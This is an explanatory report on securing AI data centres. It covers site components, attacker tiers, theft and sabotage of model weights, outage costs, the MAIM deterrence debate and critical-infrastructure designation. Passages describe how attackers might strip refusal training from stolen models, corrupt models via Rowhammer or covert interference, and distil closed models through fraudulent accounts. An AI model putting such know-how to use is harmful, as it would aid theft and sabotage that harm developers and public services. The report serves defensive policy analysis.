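# Security of AI data centres as critical infrastructure: vulnerabilities, threats and who should assess them

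## What an AI data centre consists of and how its security is described

An AI data centre is a facility whose main purpose is to train or run artificial intelligence (AI) models on large numbers of accelerators, chips specialised for the arithmetic these models need. Training a model takes weeks or months of computation, and running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. A trained model consists largely of its model weights, a very large set of learned numbers, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. People who protect these sites worry about theft of the weights, tampering with the models and interruption of the service. The cause may be an intruder on the network, a dishonest employee, a doctored component or a failed electrical transformer. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards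 and Technology (NIST), reports a lack of established standards and best practices specific to AI data centres.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centres through satellite images and permits, counts buildings as one data centre if they run AI hardware, share an owner or operator, and lie within roughly ten kilometres of each other. In late November 2026 the largest it knew of was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with 1,246 megawatts (MW) of IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware alone. Cooling and other overheads typically add 20 to 50 per cent. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's capacity figures are estimates, and it expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

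### From the grid connection to the racks

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where the AI developer OpenAI runs its models, is a useful example because Epoch AI has tracked the construction of each building. High-voltage lines carry electricity to a campus like this, and substations lower the voltage. Abilene has a 200 MW substation, a newer 1 gigawatt (GW) substation and a gas-fired power plant next to the second building, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. On-site generation has become common because the queues for grid connections are long. At least three of the seven US Stargate sites will burn gas on site, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026).

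When the main supply fails, backup generators take over, and most of them run on diesel. Plans for one site that serves the AI developer Anthropic include 238 such generators, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. In the United States, diesel is a short-term remedy because sites that emit more than 100 tons of pollutants a year face major permitting requirements, and diesel generation on a gigawatt scale could emit that much within hours.

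Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, so the cooling plant is as necessary as the power supply. Liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes their heat to a separate water circuit, which carries it out of the computer rooms. Outdoors, chillers (large refrigeration machines) move the heat into the air, either directly or through a tower where water evaporates. Rows of chillers are easy to see from above, and Epoch uses them to find data centres and estimate their power. An operator therefore can't realistically keep the location of a gigawatt site secret. Specialised computers control the pumps, chillers, generators and switchgear. Engineers call these systems operational technology (OT) to distinguish them from the machines that run the models.

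Abilene has eight main buildings, each with about 103 MW of IT power. The buildings hold racks, which are steel cabinets a little over two metres tall. A current Nvidia rack holds 72 accelerators and draws more than 100 kilowatts (kW), about as much as 100 American homes. Each accelerator has high-bandwidth memory in the same package as the chip, and this memory holds model weights during training or inference. The most valuable data on the site is therefore in the racks as well as in the storage systems.

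### The four zones of the computing environment

Guo and Tomlinson divide everything from the racks inwards into four zones. They adapt this scheme from NIST's earlier work on high-performance computing, which uses supercomputers to run scientific simulations.

The *computing zone* contains the servers, their accelerators and the networks between them. Very fast links join the accelerators within a rack, and a second high-speed network joins the racks. In training, each accelerator works on a share of the problem and must constantly exchange results with the others, so thousands of chips run and stop together as one machine. Hardware at this scale fails daily and sometimes hourly, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that a single failed server can set off a cascade that halts a run of several weeks. Operators therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model from which the run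 can restart.

The *data storage zone* holds checkpoints, training data and finished models. Raw text, images and video are kept in cheap bulk storage, while faster file systems supply data to running jobs.

The *access zone* connects the site to the outside world. Users and administrators log in here, and dedicated transfer machines move large datasets in and out. Requests to a model arrive at an AI gateway, which routes each one to a suitable server and can filter content, limit each customer's usage and log the exchange. Guo and Tomlinson regard this zone as more exposed than the same zone in a scientific supercomputer because it serves far more outsiders.

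Administrators use the *management zone* to configure the machines, schedule jobs and watch for intrusions. The zone connects to every server through a management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the server's main board. The controller has its own network connection and works independently of the server's operating system. An administrator, or an intruder who takes over the controller, can use it to restart the server or replace its firmware, the built-in software that starts the hardware.

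Guo and Tomlinson's map leaves out the site perimeter, the building, the OT behind power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff, which they assign to a companion project, though they briefly describe compromised components and insiders as threats. They use "AI data center" to mean only the computing environment, so their conclusions about "AI data center" security don't extend to the fence or the substation. The computing environment can also extend beyond a single site. Microsoft links several of its sites with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can train a model together, and those cables also need protection.

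### Training, inference and ordinary cloud computing

An ordinary cloud facility stores files, hosts websites and runs business software. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports that a conventional rack draws 5 to 10 kW, which fans and air conditioning can handle, while a rack of modern accelerators draws 80 to 120 kW or more. The higher draw affects the whole site, and a 200 MW training campus needs its own substations and high-voltage connections. Such a campus costs about $8.2 billion, roughly two-thirds of it for computing hardware, whereas the building accounted for a larger share of the cost in earlier data centres.

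Training and inference also place different demands on a data centre. A training run reads data in large batches, writes frequent checkpoints and needs thousands of accelerators to stay synchronised. Inference involves handling many small requests at once, mostly from people the operator does not know. An inference site has to accept connections from its customers, while a site that only trains can in principle have few outside connections.

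Van Nieuwerburgh adds that training can go wherever power is cheap, while inference often needs to be near population centres for speed. This seems overstated for language models. Epoch calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model needs around ten seconds to write a 1,000-word reply. The argument holds better for video or driverless cars. For chatbots, a remote campus can handle both training and inference. Operators can also divide a site among many workloads, so "training site" and "inference site" often describe only its current use.

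### Landlord, cloud operator and AI developer

Several companies may share one campus. The energy company Lancium developed the campus at Abilene. Crusoe, another developer, built the eight buildings there and leases them to the cloud company Oracle, which runs the computing capacity for OpenAI, according to Baxtel's trade directory entry *OpenAI*. The investment firms Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure own part of the project, and Oracle's lease runs for 15 years, according to the technology writer M.G. Siegler. Oracle owns the chips. Fortune (2026) reported that Crusoe is constructing two more buildings next door for Microsoft, which took over an expansion that OpenAI had declined.

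The arrangement results from the cost of these sites. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that in March 2026 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a public credit rating, so neither could easily finance such a site alone. They rent from large cloud companies with good credit, which lease buildings that outside investors have paid for. Colossus 1, an older site, also has a different owner and user, as Abilene does. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as its owner and Anthropic as its user.

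Because of this split, no single company controls everything an attacker might target. Broadly, the landlord has the grounds, the buildings and much of the power and cooling plant. The cloud operator has the servers, the internal network and the management controllers, and the AI developer has the models and the software that runs them. Leases and service contracts can make a company responsible for guarding or repairing things it doesn't own. Even so, an inspector at Abilene would need to examine Crusoe to learn much about the generators and OpenAI to learn much about the model weights.

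The companies also have reason to be wary of one another. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in which users want their data kept private, model owners want their weights safe from sabotage, and the operator has to protect the machines from malicious code a customer might bring in. Their draft leaves out the landlord because it does not cover the building.

### Threats, vulnerabilities and risk

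Security specialists distinguish between threats, vulnerabilities and risk. A *threat* is a person, group or event that could cause harm, and a *vulnerability* is a weakness through which the harm could come about. *Risk* combines the two and depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Suppose a management controller runs outdated firmware with a known flaw. The flaw is the vulnerability, and a criminal gang that searches for such flaws is the threat. The risk is high if the controller belongs to a server that holds model weights and the gang can reach it from the internet, but low if it belongs to a spare machine on an isolated network. Threats need not be hostile. Guo and Tomlinson include defective chips that pass factory testing but occasionally return a wrong result with no error message.

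The things at stake also have standard names:

- *Confidentiality* is secrecy: only people with permission can read the data. It fails if two customers use the same accelerator in turn and nothing clears its memory in between, so that the second can read what the first left behind.
- *Integrity* is freedom from tampering or corruption. Researchers have shown that an attack known as Rowhammer, which flips stored bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory cells, works on graphics chips and can badly reduce a model's accuracy.
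- *Availability* is continued service. An attacker who disables the OT of the cooling plant can force the accelerators to shut down without touching any data.

Protecting one of these can weaken another. Frequent checkpoints help availability, but each checkpoint is also a copy of the partly trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data among the routes a thief could use to steal a model.

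### RAND's five attacker tiers

The same RAND study ranks attackers in five tiers of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and pairs each tier with a level of protection meant to stop those attackers. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definitions.

| Tier | People and time | Budget for the operation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
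| OC1 | One person with some professional skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | A well-known criminal hacking group, or a disgruntled employee |
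| OC4 | 100 specialists in hacking, espionage and physical operations, one year | Up to $10 million | A standard operation by a foreign intelligence agency |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states |

The tiers describe operations, so one country can appear in more than one row. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. Each tier includes the abilities of those below it, and the boundaries are thresholds on a continuous scale. Unlike the other tiers, OC3 groups two different kinds of attacker, criminal gangs with money and tools but no inside access, and employees who start inside the organisation without those resources. RAND groups them because a robust defence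 against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures differ in part.

Two cautions apply when the scale is used for a whole data centre. First, it counts human specialists and the time they spend, using figures RAND set in 2024. Guo and Tomlinson observe that AI now lowers the barrier to entry for attackers and makes fully autonomous attacks possible, so an OC2 budget may buy more today than the table indicates. Second, RAND drew up the tiers for a study of weight theft that excluded integrity and availability. The headcounts and budgets could also describe a saboteur, but RAND's ratings of which attacks each tier can carry out cover stealing a model, not corrupting one or shutting down a site.

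## What attackers stand to gain

RAND's tiers grade attackers by capability. Attackers' aims also matter because they determine which sites are worth attacking and whether the attacker needs to stay hidden. A spy who wants to steal a model has to get data out of the building unnoticed, while an army that wants to interrupt a service can break the cooling plant and may not care about being discovered.

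### Aims and targets

Anyone who steals a model's weights gets a finished model without paying to make it. The weights of a leading model take hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing, data and labour to produce, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The institute expects sophisticated states such as China and Russia to be interested. Criminals could sell a stolen model or demand a ransom for it. Any site that holds a complete copy is a target, including inference sites as well as training campuses.

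Lisa Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, argues that the lost investment is a smaller harm than thieves' ability to strip out the training that makes a stolen model refuse dangerous requests. Thiergart co-leads a task force that wants to make RAND's highest level of protection available to US AI developers. Thiergart also worries about the theft of training methods. Weights run to terabytes, but a valuable method may be a few lines of code, which an employee can memorise. A rival that learns the methods can speed up its own research and plan better-informed sabotage. Because researchers know the methods, the developer's offices may be an easier target than the data centre.

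Slowing or corrupting a rival's training appeals mainly to states that fear falling behind. The largest training campuses are attractive targets for this because a small fault there can delay the whole run. Thiergart describes covert interference that gradually makes a model underperform, so that the developer spends months and a great deal of computing power on a disappointing result.

Attackers who want to cut off services, such as wartime enemies and extortionists, will consider inference sites and general cloud sites that also run AI. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Iranian strikes on Amazon sites in the Gulf in March 2026 interrupted banking and payments. The Pentagon runs some of its work on the same commercial clouds as banks and ride-hailing apps, so an attack on one kind of customer can also disrupt the other.

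Coercion works best if the attacker never has to carry out the threat. US agencies warn that state-sponsored hackers are already positioning themselves inside critical-infrastructure networks to be able to disrupt them in a crisis, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026). A government that knows its opponent has such access may hesitate to act. The best targets are sites that a government depends on and can't quickly replace. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, identifies the lack of a clear US posture on theft, sabotage and coercion of this kind as a significant gap. It proposes a detailed, largely classified plan of responses, such as sanctions, and a vaguer public warning.

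People who want to make a political point need an audience more than lasting damage. They may be local opponents, activists or a lone individual, and they will favour a site that is easy to see, already unpopular or linked to a famous company. States can also exploit public hostility to these sites. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes how foreign information operations could amplify local resentment of data centres and of the electricity and water projects that supply them. One attack can also serve several aims. Iran's Fars News Agency said the attack on the Bahrain site was meant to expose the role of such centres in supporting enemy military and intelligence work.

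### What lost computing time costs

Suppose a training run uses 100,000 accelerators that rent for $3 an hour each, or $300,000 an hour in total. If an attacker crashes the run an hour after the last checkpoint, the developer has to repeat that hour, which costs another $300,000. If the attacker instead damages equipment that takes 90 days to replace, the site loses 2,160 hours, worth $648 million.

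The $3 rate is realistic for the Nvidia H100, an accelerator from 2022, but probably low for newer chips. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks the prices that cloud companies advertise. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a second index, which for the H100 also draws on surveys of contract prices. The table applies the rates from both indexes to the same 100,000 accelerators.

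| Basis | Rate per hour | One hour lost | 90 days offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, SemiAnalysis | $2.82 | $282,000 | $609 million |
| Assumption above | $3.00 | $300,000 | $648 million |
| H100 reserved in advance, Sarı | $3.26 | $326,000 | $704 million |
| B300 reserved in advance, Sarı | $5.02 | $502,000 | $1.08 billion |
| B300 on demand, Sarı | $9.32 | $932,000 | $2.01 billion |

The indexes disagree widely about newer chips. For the B200, SemiAnalysis gives $3.68 and Sarı $7.99 on demand. Sarı leaves out privately negotiated contracts, and a customer renting 100,000 chips would surely negotiate, so the bottom row is likely too high for a large campus. Even so, $648 million looks like a conservative estimate for a site with current hardware. It also leaves out repairs and lost customers. The developer might struggle to rent substitutes, since Sarı could confirm availability for only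 10 per cent of B300 listings in early November 2026.

One crash a day for 90 days, each wasting an hour, would lose $27 million and about 4 per cent of the computing time. That would do little to stop a project, but it may suit an attacker who wants to slow one unnoticed, because hardware at this scale fails daily anyway.

Theft does not impose the costs of an outage, because the victim still has its copy, the training run continues and customers notice nothing. IAPS reports that Chinese state-sponsored hackers have stayed inside important US networks for months or even years without being caught. Even when a company discovers a breach, it may not tell the public or the government. OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker acted alone. Lists of known incidents are therefore likely to miss more thefts than outages.

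### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the best-known argument that states will sabotage AI projects. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage would escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres and finally to wider hostilities.

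The argument assumes that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that any state would get far enough ahead. They put China only about six months behind the United States and expect that it could steal what it failed to develop. They also think nuclear powers could protect enough weapons to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that a lead of a few months could become enormous once AI systems carry out AI research without human help, a process they call an intelligence recursion. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects progress to come in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so that there would be no single moment when one state pulls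 ahead. Past experience cannot settle this dispute, and most of the other disagreements depend on it.

Hendrycks and colleagues also assume that rivals would notice the danger in time and would rather risk a conflict than be dominated. Mazarr, of RAND, sees no sign that Washington or Beijing currently thinks this way. The danger may also be hard to notice. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that a rival's chips, computing power and data centres are an unreliable guide to its progress, because advances can also come from new algorithms, model designs or ways of learning from data. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised US policymakers in January 2025 with a strong model that needed comparatively little hardware. A state could miss a real breakthrough or attack a site that only runs consumer services. Hendrycks and Khoja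 reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal.

The next premise is that sabotage would work. Hendrycks and Khoja note that leading projects need data centres too large and too hot to bury easily, that security at most developers is lax and that the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that such attacks would mostly cause delay, because developers can return to the last good checkpoint. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could reach. In the war games the essay describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. Mazarr adds that neither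 country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

Finally, the threat has to make states hold back. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as a formula. Let V be the value of winning, π the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of acting. A first strike is worthwhile only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D) / π. With D at 100 and I at 1, V must exceed 102 if the strike has an even chance of success, and 910 if the chance is one in ten, so a strike becomes less attractive as retaliation becomes more likely. In the paper's model of a race to human-level AI, the loser cannot retaliate, so this restraint disappears. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence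 in this respect, which is why they want states to act before a rival succeeds.

A state that plans to attack early needs a line that its rival must not cross. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as that line and expect the transition from there to superintelligence to take months or years. MIRI thinks that the transition could happen too quickly for anyone to respond, and that a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney also question whether China would dare to attack, since the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja counter that deterrence often works with vague limits. As an example, they say that no one has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack, although Washington has never specified what would trigger a response.

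The case against MAIM as a source of stability is stronger than the case for it. A threat that only delays a project is unlikely to stop a government that believes its survival depends on it. But most of these objections don't refute the weaker claim that states will try to sabotage one another's projects. As Hendrycks and Khoja observe, intelligence agencies and cyber commands already have the job of spying on rivals and preparing to disrupt their technology. Delaying a rival's project may also be worthwhile in itself.

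The two sides also disagree about how to build data centres. Under MAIM, sites should stay vulnerable enough for the threat to work, so Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting them in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want an AI industry that can absorb attacks, so that an enemy has less reason to launch one.

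### Whether open models make theft pointless

Breaking in to steal a model may not be worth the risk if attackers can get one nearly as good by other means. Anyone can download an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights. Developers can also imitate a closed model by distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) cites federal findings that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models.

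How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends on the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open models take to reach scores that closed models achieved earlier. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026, and compares the later gap to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found a longer lag in hacking ability, of six to seven months, in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

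The House committees argue that the United States can no longer count on a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's finding that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, a US model that had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. This evidence is compatible with Epoch AI's figures, because open models can become dangerous even if the gap stays at roughly half a year. The gap could also widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect.

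The objection is strong for criminals and weaker states, who can download a capable model and, by the committees' account, remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. It is less convincing for a leading state, because these comparisons cover models that outsiders can test, and an intruder in a data centre might copy one that its developer has not released. Outsiders can't distil an unreleased model, and distillation wouldn't show them how it was built.

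Thiergart replies that even if theft lost its value, sabotage would become more important. Once AI systems do much of AI research, each improvement speeds up the next. Two rivals who are almost level at that point have a strong incentive to disrupt each other, because the victim might never catch up. Thiergart says nobody knows whether the fatal delay would be days, weeks or months. By Raschka's measure, the 90-day outage in the example above would use up nearly all of the closed models' lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro, if the victim were the only developer at the front and had nowhere else to train. If Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual and uneven, the developer would lose a great deal of money and a few months to the same outage, but could recover.

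## Whether AI data centres meet the definition of critical infrastructure

US law defines critical infrastructure as physical or virtual systems and assets so vital to the country that their destruction or incapacity would have "a debilitating impact" on security, national economic security, public health or safety, or any combination of these. Congress adopted this definition in 2001 in 42 U.S.C. 5195c, *Critical infrastructures protection*. The statute's findings name telecommunications, energy, finance, water and transport as networks on which business and government increasingly depend.

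The definition applies to individual systems and assets, so a data centre can meet it without any official decision about the AI industry as a whole. It also depends on what would happen if the asset stopped working. Theft of model weights, however damaging, does not stop a site from running, so it is not the kind of loss the definition describes. Tampering is harder to classify, because a model that gives a hospital wrong answers without anyone noticing has arguably lost its capacity to do its job, even though every machine still works.

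### NSM-22 and what designation brings

The federal government organises protection by sector. The current scheme comes from National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), which President Biden issued on 30 April 2024. It replaced an Obama-era directive and kept that directive's 16 sectors: chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, the defence industry, emergency services, energy, financial services, food and agriculture, government facilities, healthcare, information technology (IT), nuclear power, transport, and water. Each sector has at least one sector risk management agency, a federal agency assigned to manage its risks. For example, the Treasury is responsible for financial services and the Department of Energy for energy.

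The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), coordinates the national effort to protect critical infrastructure and is also the lead agency for several sectors, including IT and communications. Under the 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure, each lead agency assesses the risks to its sector and writes a plan to manage them. CISA prepares a cross-sector risk assessment and keeps a non-public list of "systemically important entities", according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA in the Driver's Seat Over Critical Infrastructure*. The Secretary of Homeland Security sends the President a national plan every two years. The intelligence agencies must share what they learn with infrastructure owners, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New National Security Memorandum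 on Critical Infrastructure* (2024).

People who propose to "designate" AI data centres usually mean adding a seventeenth sector with its own lead agency. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, says designation marks an industry as part of a function that people and the economy depend on. Companies in a designated sector can get security software, tailored threat intelligence, and help with incident response and continuity planning, often for free, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. Designation also affects which industries agencies put first when resources are short.

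Listing a sector as critical infrastructure does not create a security code for it. A presidential memorandum such as NSM-22 instructs federal agencies, which can bind private companies only with powers that Congress has given them. Large power companies must follow cybersecurity standards because of a 2005 energy law, not because energy is a listed sector. *Changes to Critical Infrastructure Requirements* (2025), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, warned operators to expect new security and information-sharing obligations under NSM-22, but how far an agency can go depends on its existing powers.

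Designating AI data centres as a critical infrastructure sector would not create a federal requirement for background checks on their staff. Advocates of designation sometimes blur this point. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), for example, attributes the absence of such a requirement to the absence of a sector. Nor does designation provide the legal protection for companies that share information about attacks, which comes from a separate law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law lapsed in September 2025, and Congress then revived it only until 30 September 2026, according to the same report.

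### Data centres or the whole AI sector

In June 2026, the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, proposed making AI data centres the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector, with federal minimum standards for cyber and physical security, more money and staff for CISA, and a body to coordinate water, power and data infrastructure. Its main concern is "continuity of compute", which means keeping the computing behind important services running through attacks and accidents. It argues that no federal agency is now responsible for studying the risks to data centres or leading the response to an attack on one.

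The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation drew a much wider boundary in August. Its paper *The Invisible Backbone* includes in the AI sector developers and their models, data centres, the design and manufacture of specialised chips, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. It also includes power plants and communications lines built specifically for AI computing. The gas-fired plant beside the Abilene campus would then be in both the AI and energy sectors.

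The two groups draw different boundaries because they worry about different failures. The American Security Project worries about a data centre going offline. Americans for Responsible Innovation worries more about flaws that spread, because a few companies make the models on which other industries build their products. A weakness in one of those models could affect hospitals, banks and utilities at once, even if every data centre kept running. The group therefore wants the President to designate the sector as critical infrastructure and Congress to let the executive set minimum security standards. Its separate request to Congress implies that designation alone would not be enough.

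Both groups offer evidence that the country already depends on AI. The American Security Project counts more than 440 "high-impact" uses in the public sector, where an AI system's output is the main basis for a decision that significantly affects citizens or national security. It also reports that over half of federal agencies are adopting AI agents, which act without a person directing each step, and that 60 per cent of infrastructure operators have adopted AI in some form. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites the Food and Drug Administration's use of AI in reviewing drug applications and the armed forces' use of AI tools on classified data for real-time targeting in Iran. In 2026 the Pentagon made Palantir's Maven targeting system a permanent programme, aiming to build it into command and control across the services.

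Much of this evidence shows that people use AI, not that they depend on it. In a 2024 Ernst & Young survey, 64 per cent of federal employees used AI several times a week or more, but the figure does not show what they would be unable to do without it. Banks have relied on AI to detect fraud for over a decade, according to a Treasury report cited by Americans for Responsible Innovation, but that kind of AI predates the current generation of AI data centres and doesn't necessarily need them. Other evidence suggests that even use was limited. In a 2025 MIT study cited in a footnote in *The Invisible Backbone*, 60 per cent of the organisations surveyed had evaluated generative AI tools built for businesses, but only 5 per cent had put one into full use. Adoption has grown quickly since then, so the gap has probably narrowed.

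A better test is whether people could carry on if the AI failed. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study published on 3 December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) conclude that AI is becoming essential to managing the power grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They expect AI to displace human workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in when a system fails. They compare the situation to the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet and created security problems that they still have. The displacement of workers is a forecast, but it would turn AI from a convenience into critical infrastructure. For example, a hospital can manage without its AI service for a week only if it still has enough radiologists to read every scan.

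### The four conditions applied to two sites

In the 2021 defence authorisation act, Congress asked for a way to decide which industries should be critical infrastructure sectors, and CISA proposed a framework with four conditions. The industry must be a collection of assets that provide common functions, its disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must be inadequate for managing its risks, and it must benefit from the coordination that comes with designation.

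One hypothetical AI data centre, the training site, builds models for one developer and has no other users. Another, the service site, runs finished models for military planners and for hospitals, which use them to read scans. CISA wrote its conditions for whole sectors, but applying them to these two sites shows what kind of site a new sector would need to contain.

The two sites have nearly the same equipment, including accelerators, liquid cooling and substations, and the same engineers could protect both, but their functions differ. The public uses the service site every day, while the training site supplies a product to one company and benefits the public only after the model runs somewhere else. For a hospital, the service site has more in common with an ordinary cloud facility that stores patient records than with the training site. AI data centres are therefore a coherent sector in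 terms of their buildings but less so in terms of their functions, which are what CISA's condition is about. If a rule admitted only service sites, regulators would also have to track every time a site switched between training and inference.

**Debilitating effects.** The 90-day outage in the earlier example would cost a training site's owner about $648 million in lost computing time, or roughly 0.002 per cent of annual US output, and every model already in service would keep working. The site could meet this condition only on national security grounds, if delaying AI development by a few months let a rival pull permanently ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja consider that possible, but Mazarr doubts it. A government that agreed with Hendrycks and Khoja would have reason to treat the largest training campuses as vital even though they serve nobody directly.

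Whether the service site meets the definition depends on its customers. An outage would be a nuisance if it stopped a tool for drafting discharge letters, but could lead to deaths if it stopped emergency scans or planning in the middle of a military operation. Even then, it would be hard to show that losing one site was "debilitating", since the statute's test is harm to the nation, not to a particular hospital. The site would most plausibly meet that test if many hospitals used the same service and had no substitute, or if the armed forces had no other cleared site for the work.

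**Inadequate existing rules.** The training site has the stronger claim on this criterion because fewer rules may apply to it. Federal AI systems on commercial clouds must meet the requirements of FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, so rules already cover the service site's military work. Fewer rules cover its hospital work. The American Security Project estimates that 70 to 77 per cent of infrastructure operators are private companies that fall outside FedRAMP and are instead subject to a patchwork of state laws, sector rules and voluntary guidelines. Even these may not cover a training site that serves only its developer. The American Security Project's report also notes that, without mandatory reporting, agencies and the public rarely hear about intrusions into data centres.

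Government oversight of AI in the existing sectors also has gaps. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the first AI risk assessments that the lead agencies had to submit to DHS. It recommended that DHS quickly improve its guidance, which did not fully cover how to identify potential risks or evaluate their level, and DHS agreed. The assessments dealt mainly with what AI might do to a power company or a bank, so even flawless assessments would not have covered the security of the data centres themselves.

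**Benefit from coordination.** Both sites would benefit from warnings about state hackers, and at each site several companies control part of the defences. At a House hearing in April 2026, Robert Mayer of the trade association USTelecom saw a benefit in giving data centres their own coordinating council, as MeriTalk reported. But CISA's condition concerns what designation adds, and companies can coordinate without being designated. CISA was already discussing an information-sharing centre for AI in February 2026, according to CyberScoop.

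The training site most clearly meets the condition of inadequate rules and least clearly meets the condition of debilitating effects, while the opposite is true of the service site. Neither clearly meets all four conditions today. The service site could come to meet them as its customers lose the ability to work without AI, while the training site's case depends on a contested theory about competition between states.

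### The case against a new sector

Data centres already fall within existing critical infrastructure sectors. Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told the April hearing that they are rapidly evolving components of the communications and IT sectors, but he still wants Congress to designate them as critical infrastructure. Scott Algeier, who runs the IT industry's information-sharing centre, told the same hearing that the centre's members include data centre providers, which already take part in discussions of critical infrastructure. Hayden expects the government to cover the most advanced models eventually, but thinks it could do so through existing sectors.

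The American Security Project answers that data centres fall under several sectors with different lead agencies, which prevents a consistent approach. This complaint is fair, but it doesn't fit well with the report's claim that no agency is responsible. The problem seems to be that several agencies have AI data centres as a small part of their work, and no agency has them as its main concern. A new sector would fix that, and a dedicated office inside CISA might too.

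Another objection is that computing, unlike a dam or a port, can move. If a site serving users fails, its operator can run the same models elsewhere, provided that other sites have copies of the weights and spare accelerators. Suppose an operator has ten equal sites running at 80 per cent of capacity. If one fails, the other nine can do all the work, because total demand equals eight full sites. At 95 per cent, demand equals nine and a half full sites, so the operator has to turn away about 5 per cent of requests. Even then, it could serve hospitals first and delay less urgent requests. A large training run is much harder to move, but the operator can usually postpone it.

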